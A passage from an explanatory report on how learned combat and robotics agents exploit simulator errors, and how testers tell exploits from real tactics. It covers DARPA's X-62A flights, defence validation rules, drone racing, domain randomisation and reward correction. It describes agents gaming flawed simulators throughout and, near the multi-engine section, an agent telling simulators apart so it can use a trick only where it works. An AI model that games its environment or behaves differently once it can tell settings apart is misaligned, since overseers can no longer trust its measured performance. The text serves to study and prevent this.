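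Experts may also object to an effective tactic because they find it too risky. Diplodocus, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, often played Germany as a naval power, which left its border with France weakly defended. Most French players didn't attack, because they saw no threat in a German fleet. Markus Zijlstra, an expert who played against the program, suspects that this opening would improve his average result, but he won't use all of it because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. Dharna and colleagues argue that experts keep a safety margin for the sake of consistent results, while learned agents give it up to raise their average. An air force can't replay a lost battle, so it may have good reason to keep the margin.

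Testers should therefore ask experts separately whether a tactic would work and whether anyone would risk it. They should also ask the experts to name specific obstacles to the tactic. If a pilot objects that wreckage would hit the attacker, testers can add wreckage to the simulator and run the tests again, but they can't test a vague objection such as "it looks wrong".

### Four verdicts and two cases

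Testers classify a group of wins rather than the whole agent, because the same agent may win some fights through a tactical insight and others through an exploit.

| Verdict | Evidence | What testers do with the wins |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | The behaviour fails once testers correct the assumption, and does not return after retraining | Discard them and repair the simulator |
| Insight | The behaviour returns across the plausible range, and the enemy could and would use it | Treat them as weaknesses in the system under test |
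| Real but barred by peacetime safety rules | As for an insight, but crews may not practise it | Count them, and expect little evidence from live training |
| Undecided | The result depends on an unknown value or on a test that nobody has run | Report the score with and without them |

Box surfing is an artifact. OpenAI left the movement rule unchanged, so this verdict rests on physics rather than on a rerun with a corrected rule. Retraining under a corrected rule wouldn't bring the tactic back, because no change of timing or grip would let a rider move the box, and there is no uncertain parameter to vary. The hiders would presumably also stop locking every box, which would be a second sign that the correction had worked.

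The verdict on box surfing could still change depending on what equipment the seekers represent. A small drone with propellers pushes against the air, so it could sit on a light box and drag it along. If the seekers represented such drones, the movement rule would be roughly right and box surfing might be an insight.

Heron's head-on attack is harder to judge because it may depend on the simulator omitting dispersion, collisions and wreckage all at once. Correcting these omissions one at a time could miss their combined effect. If testers added only dispersion, an agent might fly closer to be sure of hitting, which carries no penalty while the simulator ignores collisions. Turning each of the three corrections on or off gives eight versions of the simulator. Testers could quickly replay the old policy in all eight, then retrain in the version with every correction.

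Without those tests, we can't tell whether the head-on attack, as Heron's agent flew it, was an exploit or a tactical insight. The near-certain victory for whichever aircraft aimed slightly better was an artifact of the simulated gun. A head-on shot from further away, followed by an early turn, may well be a real tactic that the training rules forbid. Bell said that a tactic can frighten pilots and still be effective, but the rules have given pilots little chance to find out whether this one is.

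Real aircraft have flown a milder version of Heron's attack. Inquirer Tech quotes the US Air Force as saying that its AI-flown X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other in nose-to-nose passes at 1,200 miles an hour. Most of the damage in a simulated AlphaDogfight pass came inside that distance, so testers can learn little about the attack from these flights.

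## How are simulators checked against real flight?

In December 2022, a little over two years after the AlphaDogfight Trials, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme put learned agents in control of a real F-16. Testing agents in a real aircraft is the most direct way to find a simulator's errors. Defence programmes also have formal rules for deciding how far to trust a simulator. These rules are hard to apply to a learned opponent, because training may take it into conditions where nobody has collected flight data.

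### Verification, validation and accreditation

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) describes three checks. In verification, engineers confirm that the simulator matches its developers' specification. In validation, they determine how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that the simulator is acceptable for that use.

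A simulator can pass verification but fail validation. The AlphaDogfight simulator modeled the gun as a cone that did more damage at shorter range. If the code calculated that damage as its designers specified, the gun would pass verification, even though no real gun works that way. An official might reasonably accredit the simulator for comparing training methods, since every team had the same gun, but not for predicting who would win a real gunfight.

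A statement of intended use has to cover the kind of problem, how the users will run the simulator and what they will measure. The records must also identify the exact version that the engineers checked. The department's standard for documenting all three checks, *MIL-STD-3022* (2012), is still active and provides templates for these documents. The instruction only recommends the templates, but plans for checking simulators used in operational testing have to follow the standard's outline.

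The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets rules for simulators whose results replace live data in operational tests, which examine whether a weapon or vehicle works under realistic conditions. The rules cover models of enemy threats, so they should apply to a simulated enemy controlled by a learned policy. The organisation running the test sets the accreditation criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will accept. Several of the manual's requirements are directly relevant to exploits.

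| Requirement | What it would mean for a learned opponent |
|---|---|
| Accredit the simulator only for the region of flight that engineers have checked | Testers record where the opponent flies and compare that with the checked region |
| Collect live data under conditions that match the simulated runs | Somebody has to fly the opponent's manoeuvres, or something close to them |
| Do not validate a model with data used to create, fit or train it | Flights used to correct the simulator cannot also prove that the correction worked |
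| Describe missing or fixed parameters that could change the results | The report on a simulated gunfight mentions that the simulator has no wreckage |
| Check that accredited models still give correct results together | A sound aircraft model and a sound radar model may disagree about a target's position |

The manual also distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty from random variation shrinks as testers run more simulated fights, but a constant error in the model does not. The simulator errors behind the optimizer's curse are constant errors, so a test report that gives only a narrow confidence interval for the win rate leaves out the uncertainty that matters most here.

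### Too little data where the opponent flies

A learned opponent may spend much of its time in conditions that human pilots rarely enter. In the earlier example of a simulator with a fault at low speed and steep climb, ordinary flights were in the faulty region for one step in 10,000, while the opponent was there for a fifth of its time. An hour of ordinary flight, recorded a hundred times a second, would give engineers 36 records from that region, or about a third of a second of flying. In a one-minute fight, the opponent would spend 12 seconds there.

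Testing every condition in flight in advance isn't feasible. Suppose engineers describe a fight between two aircraft with six quantities, such as each aircraft's speed, their height and the distance between them. Testing each quantity at five values gives 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. At ten combinations a flight, testing them all would take more than 1,500 flights. Engineers can choose a much smaller set spread evenly through the range, as the manual suggests, but they may miss a simulator fault in a narrow region between the chosen points.

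It is more practical to train the opponent first, then have test pilots collect data under the conditions recorded in its fights. But if engineers then correct the simulator and retrain the opponent, it may fight under different conditions, which may require new test flights. The manual already calls for repeated rounds of prediction, live testing and refinement. Normally the system under test changes between rounds, but a learned opponent can make an old validation out of date even when nobody has changed the simulator.

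Where live data are missing, the Department of Defense allows other evidence, including sensitivity analysis, comparison with a more detailed model and expert review. Engineers may also extrapolate from a well-established physical law if they state the limits and estimate the uncertainty. Extrapolation could work well for the path of a falling shell but poorly for an aircraft close to a stall, where small changes in airflow can have large effects. Expert review is also weakest where live data are missing, because the pilots have not flown in those conditions. In some cases, the lack of live data may rule out accrediting the simulator for those conditions.

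It is also hard to decide what to compare the opponent's behaviour with. Intelligence analysts can compare a simulated missile's range with their estimates of the real one. They can't do the same for a new tactic if the learned opponent is meant to find tactics that no enemy has used yet. It would be sensible to validate the simulated capabilities of the enemy's aircraft, sensors and weapons, and to judge the tactics separately.

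### Where the rules stop short

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's companion manual on testing AI-enabled systems, does not provide rules for learned opponents because it explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, along with generative AI, until test procedures for them mature. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples.

The simulation manual still applies to a simulated enemy despite the exclusion, but testers have no official procedure for problems peculiar to reinforcement learning, such as an agent that learns to exploit the simulator's errors. For test environments that combine live and simulated elements, the AI manual focuses validation on the performance of the department's own system and its surroundings. Testers who followed that wording closely could spend most of their effort validating their own aircraft and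 too little validating the simulated enemy's gun.

Some of its ideas would still help. Testers must consider that repeated training on the same inputs can produce different models, and must withhold some test data from the developers. For a learned opponent, this would mean training it several times and reserving some flight records, or a second simulator, that its developers have never seen.

In July 2026, the Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, showed no change to either document since both were issued in December 2024. (Department of War is the name the department now uses.) *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended more iterative testing and closer involvement of testers. As of March 2026, the department planned to revise its weapon testing policies by the end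 of the year. The report's recommendations concern the speed and organisation of testing, so the revision may not deal with reinforcement learning.

### What happened on the X-62A

DARPA used the X-62A, a modified F-16 also known as VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft). In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Chris Cotting, director of research at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, describes it as a simulator laboratory crammed into an F-16. Two human pilots stayed in the cockpit for safety.

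DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how developers trained their agents on simulated F-16s, then loaded the software into a real aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base in California and made several flights over a few days in December 2022. In a video released with a later programme update, Colonel James Valpiana, commandant of the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School, said this was the first time machine-learning agents had controlled a fighter's flight path (DefenseScoop, 2024).

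The team made 21 test flights in three periods between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023, the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. According to Fox Business's *Air Force confirms first successful AI dogfight*, the team established safety with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to offensive ones and then to nose-to-nose engagements. This order let them deal with simpler problems before the two aircraft flew towards each other. If the reported 1,200 miles an hour was their closing speed, the aircraft were just over a second from meeting when 2,000 feet apart.

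An agent flying near a person also has to follow the training rules that human pilots follow. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the agent that beat a human pilot in the simulator had not been trained to follow them. Regardless of who wins, testers can measure how often an agent breaks these rules by coming too close or attacking from a forbidden angle, and compare the results from the simulator and the aircraft. If an agent broke a distance limit in flight but never in simulation, that would point to an error in the simulated movement, sensing or delays.

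Engineers updated the flight control laws overnight and flew the new version the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Over the whole campaign, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. That is an average of nearly 5,000 lines a flight. This average reflects how fast the team worked, but it doesn't measure the simulator's error, because engineers change software for many reasons.

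Rapid software changes help development but make validation harder. If engineers change the software after a successful flight, that flight is only indirect evidence about the new version. Even if all 21 flights had used the same software and none had shown a particular fault, the fault could still occur in up to 13 per cent of flights, at 95 per cent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/21)).

### What the flights left open

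Neither the Air Force Research Laboratory nor DARPA said whether the human or the machine won, so nobody outside the programme can compare an agent's win rate in the air with its win rate in the simulator. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, told Defense One (2024) that asking who won would miss much of what the team had tested, and that the purpose was to show a way to test such agents safely in air combat. That is a reasonable aim for a first campaign, and a win or a loss in a few fights would have been weak evidence.

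After the first flights, Hefron said the team had met no major problems but had seen some differences from the simulated results. DARPA did not describe the differences, which could have been small errors in the aircraft's response or a tactic that stopped working. The public record therefore doesn't show whether any simulated manoeuvre failed in the air.

There are good reasons not to publish some of this information. The simulation manual requires programmes to protect validation reports that reveal a weakness an enemy could use. An enemy could also learn something about the tactics that worked in flight from a list of those that worked only in simulation.

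Even full results would have left part of the simulator unchecked. Crewed aircraft don't fire at each other in practice dogfights, so software still has to decide which shots hit.

| Part of the fight | What a live flight without live weapons can check |
|---|---|
| Aircraft movement and control delays | Almost everything within the safety limits |
| Sensors | Only what the agent measures for itself; a position sent by the other aircraft's data link would hide sensor errors |
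| Guns and missiles | Whether the aircraft can reach a firing position, but not whether the shot would hit |
| Collisions and wreckage | Nothing, because the safety limits keep the aircraft apart |
| Physical strain on the human pilot | The strain is real |

An agent flying a real F-16 could still beat a real pilot only because of an error in how the gun is simulated. Where the training rules forbid a manoeuvre, such as a head-on attack to within 500 feet, test flights can't check how the simulator models it. Testers have to record that part of the simulator as unchecked rather than record the tactic as a failure.

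DARPA says it continued the X-62A demonstrations in 2024. More such flights could considerably improve the model of how the aircraft moves without making the models of guns and missiles any less uncertain.

### Uncertain sensors and missiles

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme addresses the harder case of several aircraft fighting beyond visual range. One of its aims is to build models of sensors, weapons and other equipment that run quickly, represent their own uncertainty and improve as new data arrive. DARPA planned to use crewed F-16s as test aircraft before moving to uncrewed ones.

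Adding random noise to a simulator is not enough to represent uncertainty. Suppose analysts think that a certain missile hits between 30 and 70 per cent of the time, and a designer sets the rate at 50 per cent and lets the simulator decide each shot at random. An aircraft that fires two missiles would then hit at least once in 75 per cent of fights. After a million fights, testers would know that figure very precisely, but it would still depend on the designer's guess. The correct figure would be 51 per cent if the missile's true hit rate is 30 per cent, and 91 per cent if it is 70 per cent.

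When a missile's hit rate is uncertain, testers can run the fights separately at several hit rates to find where the opponent stops winning, as they can with the unknown scatter of an enemy's gun. A missile trial or better intelligence might then narrow the range of plausible hit rates enough to show whether the opponent would still win.

Flight tests can check some parts of a simulator better than others. An F-16 can record how often its radar loses a turning target, and engineers can use those records to improve the radar model. But testers cannot fire enemy missiles at a crewed aircraft to measure how often they hit. The same limit applies to the missile-evasion agents that Lockheed Martin and students at the Test Pilot School worked on in 2025. A real aircraft can test whether an agent flies the escape manoeuvre correctly, but the incoming missile has to be simulated.

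### Correcting a simulator for drone racing

Drone racing avoids most of these difficulties. There are no weapons to simulate and a crash destroys only a small drone, so researchers can run the whole contest in real flight. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a policy called Swift in a simulator, corrected the simulator with data from real flights, and raced Swift against human champions. This is the clearest measured case of the method, although it doesn't involve combat.

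The first simulator slightly misrepresented how Swift, a racing drone, estimated its position and how it responded to commands. Swift estimated its position from an onboard camera and motion sensors, and those estimates drifted during fast flight. The air around the spinning propellers also pushed the drone in ways that the simulator's simple equations left out.

Kaufmann and colleagues flew the policy on the real track while external motion-capture cameras recorded the drone's true position. They compared these recordings with the simulator's output and the onboard sensors' readings. The differences are called residuals, and a residual model predicts them. Adding this model to the original simulator keeps the known physics and corrects only the remaining error.

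For the drone's movement, the team averaged the residuals from the five recorded moments most similar to the current one. In simplified form, the corrected acceleration is

$$a_{\text{corrected}}(s,u) = a_{\text{sim}}(s,u) + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i \in N(s,u)} \big[a_i - a_{\text{sim}}(s_i,u_i)\big]$$

Here s is the drone's state, u is the command, a_i is the acceleration measured at recorded moment i, and N(s, u) is the set of the five recorded moments most similar to s and u. Suppose the real drone accelerated less than predicted in all five, by 1.2, 1.6, 1.4, 1.7 and 1.6 metres per second squared. The simulator subtracts the average, 1.5, from its predicted acceleration. Without this correction, the simulated position would be off by about 19 centimetres after the drone flew for half a second without adjusting its commands.

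Errors in the position estimate were less regular, so the team modeled them with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts both a likely error and how far the error may vary. During further training, the simulator drew many different error patterns from this model, and the policy had to learn to fly well with all of them.

The team then continued training in the corrected simulator and raced Swift against three champions on an indoor track with seven gates.

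| Human pilot | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

Swift also recorded the fastest race, half a second quicker than the best human time. It won 15 of 25 races, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 41 to 77 per cent for its win rate. The races therefore support the claim that Swift flew at champion level, but they don't establish that it was better than the champions. The races alone also can't show how much of its success came from the residual models.

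Four of Swift's ten losses came from colliding with the other drone, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower. The residual models corrected the simulated drone's movement and its estimate of its own position, so Swift would not have learned from them how a rival behaves. Swift flew for the fastest time whether it was ahead or behind, while a human pilot with a safe lead could slow down and take fewer risks.

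In April 2025, an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions outside the laboratory, in a knockout competition in Abu Dhabi. The result is further evidence that learned control can work at racing speed on a real drone, though testers can't tell from the win which corrections to the simulator mattered.

Two features of Kaufmann and colleagues' method would carry over to military tests. The flight data came from flights flown by the learned policy, so they covered the conditions that the policy reached. The races were also separate from the flights used to fit the corrections, and the Department of Defense requires this separation for validation.

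The method averages the nearest five records even when the nearest one is a poor match. A policy that trains for long enough in the corrected simulator could therefore find and exploit a region where the correction's errors help it. To guard against this, engineers can measure how far the retrained policy strays from the recorded flights and fly it again when the distance grows. Another test takes an afternoon with a racing drone, but testing an enemy fighter would require an aircraft the engineers probably don't have.

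## How can exploits be prevented without losing useful surprises?

Swift's developers used flight data to correct some errors in the simulator where the drone-racing system trained. Designers can also change the reward, vary the simulated conditions or train in several simulators at once. Any of these changes may suppress sound tactics along with the exploits.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | Evidence |
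|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the error | The simulator | Somebody has to find the error first, and the agent needs retraining | Successful repairs in games and robotics |
| Penalise the behaviour | The reward | May forbid a real tactic | Stopped racing cars scraping walls, but did not stop hiders trapping seekers |
| Randomise the simulation | Physical values, sensor noise and delays | Harder training and a more cautious agent | Helped a small robot when the noise was realistic |
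| Score transferability | How training ranks policies | Trials on real equipment | Robot experiments |
| Correct the reward for unrealistic transitions | The reward | Records of real transitions | Worked on three of four simulated robot tasks |
| Train in several engines | The set of simulators | Work to make the engines compatible | Better results in an engine the agent had not seen |

### Repairs and penalties

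Fixing a simulator error removes the reason to exploit it. After the StarCraft designers stopped the built-in combat program from taking over stray units, agents could no longer win fights by leaving the field. The fix did not penalise any movement, so agents could still retreat when it was useful.

Designers can repair only the errors they have found, and training then favours whichever remaining error helps most. After physicists fixed one gap in their model of carbon atoms, the algorithm used a second. Retraining after each repair can also take weeks.

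A penalty is quicker to add, but its size must be chosen carefully. In hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues took 10 points from agents that strayed too far outside the play area. A hider could earn at most 144 points in a game, one for each step after the preparation period. If the penalty applied at every step, a hider outside the area would lose a net 9 points a step. If it applied only once, a hider that ran away could still finish with 134 points and would have little reason to stay inside.

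The same penalty would forbid a sound tactic if the arena represented open country. A penalty also leaves the simulator's error in place, so another team training an agent in the same simulator with its own reward may get the same exploit.

Penalties are easier to defend when they represent a real loss that the simulator leaves out, as with the racing cars and the wall. In a dogfight simulator without collisions, for example, designers could penalize an agent by the value of its aircraft for a pass that would have ended in a crash. The penalty would be smaller for a cheap drone than for a crewed fighter, and both could still attack head-on.

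### Noise that hides a simulator's faults

Designers can use randomisation without knowing exactly what is wrong with a simulator. In *Noise and the reality gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested a proposal that two of them had made earlier, to add more noise to a simulator than the real robot experiences and so blur the details that the simulator gets wrong. A controller that worked despite the noise could not depend on those details.

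Researchers built a simulator of Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across, from measurements of its sensors and motors. An evolutionary algorithm then developed controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. The researchers ran the simulator with no noise, with the noise they had measured on the real robot, and with twice that noise, doing five runs for each level and task. They then loaded the controllers into the real robot and scored out of 10 how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

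| Noise in the simulator | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as measured | 6.8 | 5.4 |

One controller that evolved without noise circled the arena by turning exactly 90 degrees every time. The real robot never turned by exactly the same amount twice, so it left this route and hit objects on its blind side.

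Too much noise in the simulator led to a different exploit. One light-seeking controller used two sensors that were both barely lit when the robot faced the lamp. The extra noise sometimes raised both readings together, which drove the simulated robot forward. The real sensors' readings varied too little for this to happen, so the real robot jittered from side to side and occasionally backed into the rear wall. The match between its simulated and real behavior scored 2 out of 10.

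Jakobi and colleagues call their support for the blurring idea inconclusive. The controllers transferred well even though the simulator ignored differences between individual sensors, which suggests that noise compensated for some of the simulator's omissions. But results were best with realistic noise and got worse when more was added. The evidence is also thin, because the researchers scored the behaviour themselves and each average covers only five runs.

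### Randomising physics, sensors and delays

The modern method, domain randomisation, varies the simulator itself from one training episode to the next. The agent looks for the policy with the best average result:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right]$$

As before, θ determines the policy, ξ stands for the varied quantities and J is the expected return. The designer chooses p, the distribution from which the simulator draws those quantities.

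*H2-COMPACT* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots that carry objects with people, describes a typical method. At the start of each episode, the simulator changes the ground friction and the weight of the robot's body, and applies random pushes. The team checked the trained policy in a second physics engine before using a real robot. Designers of a simulated enemy could similarly vary an aircraft's weight, drag, radar error and control delay.

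In an invented example, a trick wins 95 per cent of fights if the control delay is below 70 milliseconds and 20 per cent otherwise, while a sound tactic wins 60 per cent at any delay. If the simulator always uses 50 milliseconds, training will favour the trick. If the delay varies evenly between 50 and 250 milliseconds across fights, it is below 70 milliseconds in only a tenth of them. The trick then wins 27.5 per cent overall, so training will favour the sound tactic.

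*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) describes domain randomisation as often effective but sensitive to which quantities the designer varies and over what ranges. In hide-and-seek, random walls even helped agents learn box surfing, because the randomisation changed the layout but not the faulty movement rule.

### Why varying a gun's range does not add bullets

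Randomisation works poorly against a structural error, one present in every version of the simulator. The AlphaDogfight gun is an example. Suppose designers had varied its maximum range between 2,000 and 4,000 feet but kept the same kind of damage formula. A perfect head-on pass at a closing speed of 900 knots would then do between 0.49 and 1.15 units of damage, instead of always 0.82. Agents might learn to rely less on a single pass.

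But whatever their range, these guns would still turn a slightly better aim into an almost certain win. The simulated guns fire no shells, so changing their range can't add the luck involved in hitting with real ones.

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), writing about robots in *PolySim*, call even extensive randomisation "structurally limited", because the simulator computes contact, motion and motor forces the same way whatever values it receives. To randomise the structure, designers have to write an alternative model, such as a second gun model with shells, and use each model in some of the fights. This makes sense when nobody knows which model is right, but designers should replace a model they know is wrong.

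### Training in several physics engines

Existing simulators can also provide structural variety. Lei and colleagues trained humanoid robot policies in three simulators at once: IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis. A program between the simulators and the learner converted units, matched friction and motor settings as closely as possible, and gave the policy the same kind of information from each. The remaining differences, such as how each engine calculates contact, provided the variety.

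The policies learned to copy 14 human movements. Lei and colleagues then tested them in a fourth simulator, MuJoCo, where an attempt failed if the average error in body position ever exceeded half a metre. The policies trained in three simulators had a success rate 52.8 per cent higher than those trained only in IsaacSim. They also ran on a real Unitree G1 robot without further training.

This is encouraging, but the team left ordinary randomisation out of the MuJoCo test to isolate the effect of mixing simulators, so the figure doesn't show how much a designer who already varies friction and weight would gain from mixing. The simulators were also not fully independent, since IsaacGym and IsaacSim both use PhysX.

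Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that a mixture of simulators has a smaller gap from reality than any one of them. The proof assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than the best single simulator. It uses the best possible mixture, which nobody can identify without knowing how reality behaves.

Whether the assumption holds depends on where the simulators make errors. Suppose simulator A misplaces a robot by 10 centimetres after hard landings but is right in fast turns, while simulator B is right after hard landings but misplaces the robot by 10 centimetres in fast turns. A policy trained equally in both faces an average error of 5 centimetres in each situation, half the worst error of either simulator alone. But if A is off by 10 centimetres after hard landings and B by 6, the average is 8, and training in B alone would have been better.

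Recent work suggests that physics engines differ in useful ways. In a 2026 experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a can placed inside a simulated basket flew out far more often in PhysX than in MuJoCo. The experiment did not train a policy in both engines, so it shows only that an exploit of one engine's contact errors might not work in the other.

An agent may also learn to recognise which simulator it is in. Suppose a trick wins 90 per cent of fights in one simulator and 10 per cent in each of two others, while a sound tactic wins 60 per cent in all three. The trick averages 37 per cent, so training should favour the sound tactic. But if the agent can tell the simulators apart by how its aircraft responds, it can use the trick in the first, use the sound tactic in the others, and average 70 per cent. Testers therefore need to keep one simulator out of training, as Lei and colleagues did with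 MuJoCo.

### Scoring how well a behaviour will transfer

In 2013, Sylvain Koos and colleagues proposed the transferability approach, which gives every behaviour two scores, one for its success in the simulator and one for how closely the real robot is likely to match the simulation. The team runs a few behaviours on the real robot and measures how much each differs from its simulation. A statistical model then uses those measurements to estimate the second score for the other behaviours.

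The algorithm keeps the best compromises between the two scores. Suppose one air-combat tactic wins 90 per cent of simulated fights but transfers badly, another wins 70 per cent and transfers well, and a third wins 60 per cent and transfers badly. The algorithm would discard the third and keep the other two, so designers could still see the first tactic and decide whether to investigate it.

The second score is only as reliable as the real trials. The model has little data on behaviour unlike anything the team has run. In air combat, the trials also would not test the effect of gunfire.

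### Correcting the reward one transition at a time

Eysenbach and colleagues adjust the reward at each step instead of scoring whole behaviours. Adaptive stress testing also takes reward away for unlikely events, but here the measure is how much more likely an event is in the simulator than in reality. When action a in state s leads to state s′, the agent receives the extra reward

$$\Delta r = \log p_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s, a) - \log p_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s, a)$$

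The correction is zero if the event is equally likely in both worlds, and negative if it is more likely in the simulator.

For example, suppose a slow aircraft pulls into a steep climb. In the simulator it keeps flying 80 per cent of the time and stalls 20 per cent of the time. A real aircraft would keep flying only 8 per cent of the time. When the simulated aircraft keeps flying, the correction is

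$$\Delta r = \ln 0.08 - \ln 0.80 = \ln 0.1 \approx -2.30$$

When it stalls, the agent receives a bonus of ln(0.92 ÷ 0.20), or about 1.53, because stalling is the more realistic result. On average, attempting the climb lowers the agent's reward by 0.8 × 2.30 − 0.2 × 1.53, or about 1.54 points. Training will discourage the climb if it gains the agent 1 point in the fight, but the agent will still do it if it gains 10. Designers therefore have to consider the correction when setting the size of the ordinary reward.

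Nobody knows these probabilities for a real aircraft, so the method estimates the correction with two classifiers, programs that guess whether a recorded step came from the simulator or from reality. One sees the state, the action and the result. The other sees only the state and the action. The correction is the difference between their log-odds:

$$\Delta r = \log\frac{q(\text{real} \mid s, a, s')}{q(\text{sim} \mid s, a, s')} - \log\frac{q(\text{real} \mid s, a)}{q(\text{sim} \mid s, a)}$$

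Suppose the second classifier gives a 10 per cent chance that the climb was real, which is odds of 1 to 9. The first classifier, which also takes into account that the aircraft kept flying, gives odds of 1 to 90. These odds are ten times lower, so the correction is again −2.30. Without the second classifier, the agent would lose reward just for being in situations that are common in the simulator and rare in the real records. Eysenbach and colleagues found that leaving out this classifier made the results considerably worse.

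### What the reward correction achieved

In the simplest experiment, the agent had to cross a grid that had an obstacle in the real version but not in the simulator. Ordinary training produced a policy that ran into the obstacle. With the correction, the agent learned to go round it, even though it still trained in the simulator without the obstacle. The method can therefore handle some structural errors that randomisation would miss.

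The team then tried four tasks with simulated robots. In three, one of the robot's joints worked in the practice simulator but not in the target world. In the fourth, the practice simulator left out an obstacle. The target worlds were also simulations.

Policies trained without the correction did much worse in the target world. On three of the four tasks, the corrected policies did at least as well as policies trained directly in the target world, with a fifth to a tenth as much experience from it. On two of the tasks, the older method of training in the simulator and then continuing in the target world worked just as well.

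For the first 100,000 steps of one run, Eysenbach and colleagues calculated the correction but did not add it to the reward. The correction became steadily more negative as the agent learned to exploit the joint that would be broken in the target world. Once they added it to the reward, it rose again and was about zero after a million steps.

The method assumes that anything that can happen in reality can also happen in the simulator. A dogfight simulator without shells or wreckage breaks this assumption, and an agent trained in it can never practise avoiding either. The method still worked on the obstacle task, which also broke the assumption to some extent because a robot could bounce off the obstacle only in the target world. But a robot can learn to go round an obstacle without practising bouncing off it, while an agent probably does need practice with shells to survive cannon fire.

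The method also needs real records of the states and actions that the agent tries. If nobody has flown a manoeuvre, both classifiers will assign a probability of almost 1 that it came from the simulator, and the difference between their estimates will be unreliable. Eysenbach and colleagues addressed this by running the current policy in the target world for one step for every ten in the simulator. An air force could rarely do this with an enemy's aircraft.

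### What constraints cost

Most of these remedies discourage some behaviours during training, and designers can't be sure that all of those behaviours are exploits. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation produces both breakthroughs and exploits. They quote David Silver on AlphaGo Zero, a later Go program that learned by self-play. During 40 days of training, it rediscovered the corner openings that people had developed over thousands of years, then abandoned some of them for its own, which professionals now study.

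If the Go program's designers had rewarded it for staying close to human play, it might have kept the old openings. The constraint would have had no benefit, because a Go simulator is exact and has no errors to exploit. Keeping a simulated fighter close to recorded human flights would also suppress new tactics, but it would suppress exploits too, so the constraint might be worthwhile.

Removing an easy trick may increase the number of useful surprises, since constraints don't always make an opponent less inventive. AlphaStar's agents played worse without their action limits, and the StarCraft agents that walked off the field had learned to do little else.

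Testers can instead let the opponent search freely, then sort its wins using replays and the patch-and-retrain test. The next table compares the two approaches with invented numbers.

| | Free search | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits among the strange wins | 70 | 10 |
| Tactical insights among them | 30 | 18 |
| Wins to diagnose | 100 | 28 |

With the constraint, testers have 72 fewer diagnoses to make but miss 12 insights. Free search is the better choice if each diagnosis takes only a quick replay. But if each takes a month of retraining, few teams could sort all 100 wins, and insights that haven't been separated from the exploits are of little use. Free search also leaves a record of tactics that a constraint would have suppressed, so testers can reconsider them when they learn more about the enemy's equipment.

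Testers can reduce the work of sorting by using the reward correction as a label. During those first 100,000 steps, Eysenbach and colleagues calculated the correction but did not apply it. A tester could let an opponent train freely in the same way, then start by checking the wins whose steps have the most negative corrections. This would not discourage any tactic during training, though the labels would still be unreliable where real data are missing.

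Whether to constrain the opponent also depends on what the test is for. Developers looking for weaknesses in an aircraft have good reason to let the opponent search freely, because missing a real tactic may be worse than spending a week on an exploit. A constrained opponent is safer when an official needs a win rate to decide whether to buy the aircraft, since every exploit that testers haven't separated from real tactics distorts the figure. None of the studies above compares the two approaches on the same opponent, so this advice is based on reasoning about their drawbacks.

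Testers could use a free opponent first and then a constrained one. They would repair the errors they know about, vary the quantities they are unsure of, and train the free opponent to look for weaknesses. They would then sort its wins into simulator exploits and sound tactics, and repair any new errors before training the constrained opponent to produce the score. They should also run the aircraft against the free opponent's sound tactics, because the constrained opponent may never use them.
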